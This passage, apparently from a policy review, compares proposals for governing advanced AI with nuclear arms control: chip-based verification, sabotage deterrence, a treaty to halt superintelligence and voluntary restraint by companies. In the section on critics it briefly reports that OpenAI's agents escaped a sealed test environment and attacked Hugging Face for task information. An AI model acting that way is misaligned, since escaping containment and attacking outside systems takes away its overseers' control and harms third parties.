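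The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions to govern AI, rather than a single agency. That may be easier to achieve, but a developer could avoid oversight in areas that none of the institutions covers.

### "Chips for Peace" and an adapted non-proliferation treaty

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz summarises, takes Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace as its precedent. It proposes that member countries regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members.

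One objection is that a club of rich countries would widen the gap between its members and everyone else. O'Keefe's promise to share benefits is meant to answer this. But sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities, as it did under Atoms for Peace, when countries that received civilian nuclear technology also gained skills and plants they could use for weapons. Members could reduce this risk by letting poorer countries use computers in supervised data centres, since a supplier can cut off access more easily than it can recover an exported chip.

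Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager have suggested an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set norms for its use and share its benefits. Belfield's version would let only states with adequate domestic regulation have powerful chips.

Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the conditions for such a treaty exist. In their view, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think the major powers would first need to agree on what a stable balance in AI looks like.

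Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their treaty with a verification regime and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants faced the same trade-off in 1946 and chose international ownership. Emery-Xu and colleagues also identify steps that would help under all three arrangements, so governments can start before choosing one.

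*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AI with human-level abilities. It suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. But Vaynman and Volpe found that governments rarely reach agreements on technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to separate, so the cartel would have to solve a problem that caused many earlier talks to fail.

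### Verification through chips

Baker (2023) studied how nuclear treaties checked compliance. According to Hatz, he concluded that AI verification might become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that inspectors concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and governments develop the methods in advance.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes possible methods for governing compute. Governments could keep a register of chips and check who buys them. Manufacturers could build chips that limit the total computation used for training. The paper acknowledges that many of the hardware methods are not ready.

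The main difficulty is that a fixed ceiling goes out of date as training methods improve. Proposals often start at 10^25 FLOP, which about 3,250 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep blocking the same capability, regulators would have to lower the ceiling as follows:

| Time from now | Ceiling | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
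|---|---:|---:|
| Today | 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 |
| Three years | about 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 120 |
| Five years | about 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the ceiling regularly, using tests that show when a model reaches an old level of performance with less computation. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its thresholds without a full parliamentary vote. Revision keeps the rule current but doesn't help inspectors find 13 chips. In the 1990s, American officials kept raising their limits on computer exports because too many ordinary machines exceeded them. AI regulators would instead have to keep lowering their limits, which would bring more ordinary users under inspection each time. Chip verification therefore looks most useful for the largest projects, and for a limited number of years.

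### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tried to use superintelligence to dominate other states would expect them to sabotage its project. They might covertly spoil its training runs or, if that failed, damage its data centres.

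Sabotage may only delay a determined government, though. According to the Belfer Center, Israel's 1981 raid made Iraq try harder to build a bomb. The strikes on Iran in 2025 left much of its enriched uranium intact and ended most inspections. A state that has already trained an AI model can also keep copies elsewhere. Rivals would have to judge when an AI project was becoming dangerous, and a mistake could lead to war.

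Supporters of the idea want states to reduce that risk by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, making data centres easier to observe and building them far from cities. A large data centre is much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. But openness helps an attacker choose targets, which is why Iran has resisted inspections since the strikes.

Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* gives another reason for doubt, although it covers the AI race in general. Cold War deterrence became stable as the same rational players faced each other repeatedly, but AI capabilities have changed greatly within months, and AI systems may act in ways that neither government chose.

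### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks. A similar proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, cites earlier arms control and non-proliferation agreements as precedents and relies on verification to keep the treaty stable.

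Members might refuse to give up their lead if countries outside the treaty could still build superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the treaty could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders.

That reply depends on how long the coalition keeps control of chips. Without China, the coalition would currently face a country with many advanced chips and a growing chip industry. If China joined, the remaining countries would find it much harder to build a rival project. The treaty's prospects therefore depend mostly on whether Washington and Beijing would both sign, as the Baruch Plan's depended on Washington and Moscow.

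The gene-splicing pause is a closer precedent for a halt on superintelligence than most arms treaties. Scientists replaced the pause with graded precautions within a year, and these rules were relaxed only after experiments had shown that the danger was smaller than feared. Governments would find it harder to agree on what evidence should end a halt on superintelligence, because testing a dangerous system might itself be dangerous.

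### Why secrecy may not leave time for safety work

Because of the Manhattan Project's record, Ord rejects plans in which a developer leaves much of its safety work until it is close to building very powerful AI and relies on secrecy to hold rivals back until then. As Hatz summarises his argument, key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety.

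Soviet scientists still lacked the uranium and factories to build an atomic bomb after spies had given them the ideas. Chip controls might likewise preserve a lead in AI that secrecy cannot, though they would help much less if a rival stole a finished model.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy also damages the trust that cooperation needs and makes decisions worse. Groves's forecast of a long monopoly, for example, went largely unchallenged.

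### Rules for behaviour and shared safety technology

Klyman and Piliero propose restricting how states use AI more than which AI they have. They cite a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and suggest a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is another precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous naval manoeuvres and gave each other advance notice of them. AI powers could likewise report dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs.

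Such rules can outlast changes in technology because they do not depend on a performance threshold, but many violations are hard to detect. Klyman and Piliero also suggest borrowing from the Biological Weapons Convention, though the Soviet Union hid tens of thousands of weapons workers from that treaty's other members.

Rivals can also share technology that makes accidents less likely. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about *permissive action links*, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, a former American security official, has called for an equivalent for AI. Simple tools are a more promising start. Ding (2024), in another study that Hatz reviews, warns that cooperation on more complex safety technologies takes much more trust, because each side may have to reveal sensitive details of its own systems.

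### The critics of the nuclear analogy

The Foreign Affairs essay argues that admirers of nuclear governance overrate its success. Pressure from the superpowers, cost and domestic politics kept many states from building nuclear weapons, often more than international institutions did. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the United States sent fighters carrying nuclear weapons to escort it.

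This is a good reason not to treat the nuclear system as a complete model, but a weaker reason to ignore its separate parts, such as inspections, which can be useful even where luck and alliances mattered more. The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme, but the Belfer Center's account contradicts this.

AI Frontiers argues that pursuing a nuclear-style agency takes time away from more practical work. It prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and existing regulators that know their industries. These seem well suited to products that everyone wants to be safe, but they are less useful against a government or group that wants a dangerous capability. AI Frontiers also accepts that export controls can gain time, and says the important question is how to use it. Many supporters of the controls would agree.

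Gibbons uses the comparison to show how far AI falls short of nuclear standards. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company can release a powerful model without any comparable check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that if advanced AI is as dangerous as some experts claim, it should be protected as strictly as nuclear weapons, though she doubts this is possible once models have spread.

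Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may also mislead people about how an AI disaster would happen. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Chakravorti (2026) nonetheless thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison than electrification, because AI and nuclear weapons both carry systemic risks and arrived before institutions were ready for them. These views are compatible, since a technology can threaten whole societies even if it does its damage gradually.

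### Appeals and first steps

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Neither government had much reason to want AI to make that decision, which probably made the agreement easier to reach. The agreement covers only this use of AI and does not limit how capable AI may become.

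China published a global action plan the following year that called for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect little from international rules, and least from those China proposes. They consider advanced AI essential to being a great power, so in their view no great power would give it up. American officials had similar doubts about Gromyko's plan in 1946.

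Some companies have voluntarily held back models. Anthropic first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with trusted organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced model. Gibbons calls these steps modest and argues that only rules binding every company would be enough. Companies can also suffer for their restraint. When Anthropic objected to possible uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Defense Department ended its contract and declared the company a "supply chain risk". Courts found the department's action unlawful.

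In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on governments to stop the release of risky models. By September he was urging rival developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down voluntarily so that regulators could catch up. President Trump, who has said that "whoever wins AI wins", saw no reason to slow down while the United States was ahead. Kluth thinks Beijing feels it can't slow down while it is behind.

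Whether pacing can work depends partly on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a race between them is worth 1, and restraint while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 4, the two sides are in a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises alone cannot keep them from racing.

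If racing alone is worth only 1, because an uncontrolled system could hurt the winner too, the situation becomes what game theorists call a *Stag Hunt*. A government then does better to hold back if it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Inspections could make it more confident that its rival is holding back. Evidence of the danger could also help by changing what governments expect to gain.

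LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. A government that cannot inspect its own companies would have little to show a foreign inspector. But domestic rules cannot bind a rival country, and fear of that rival is a common argument against adopting them.
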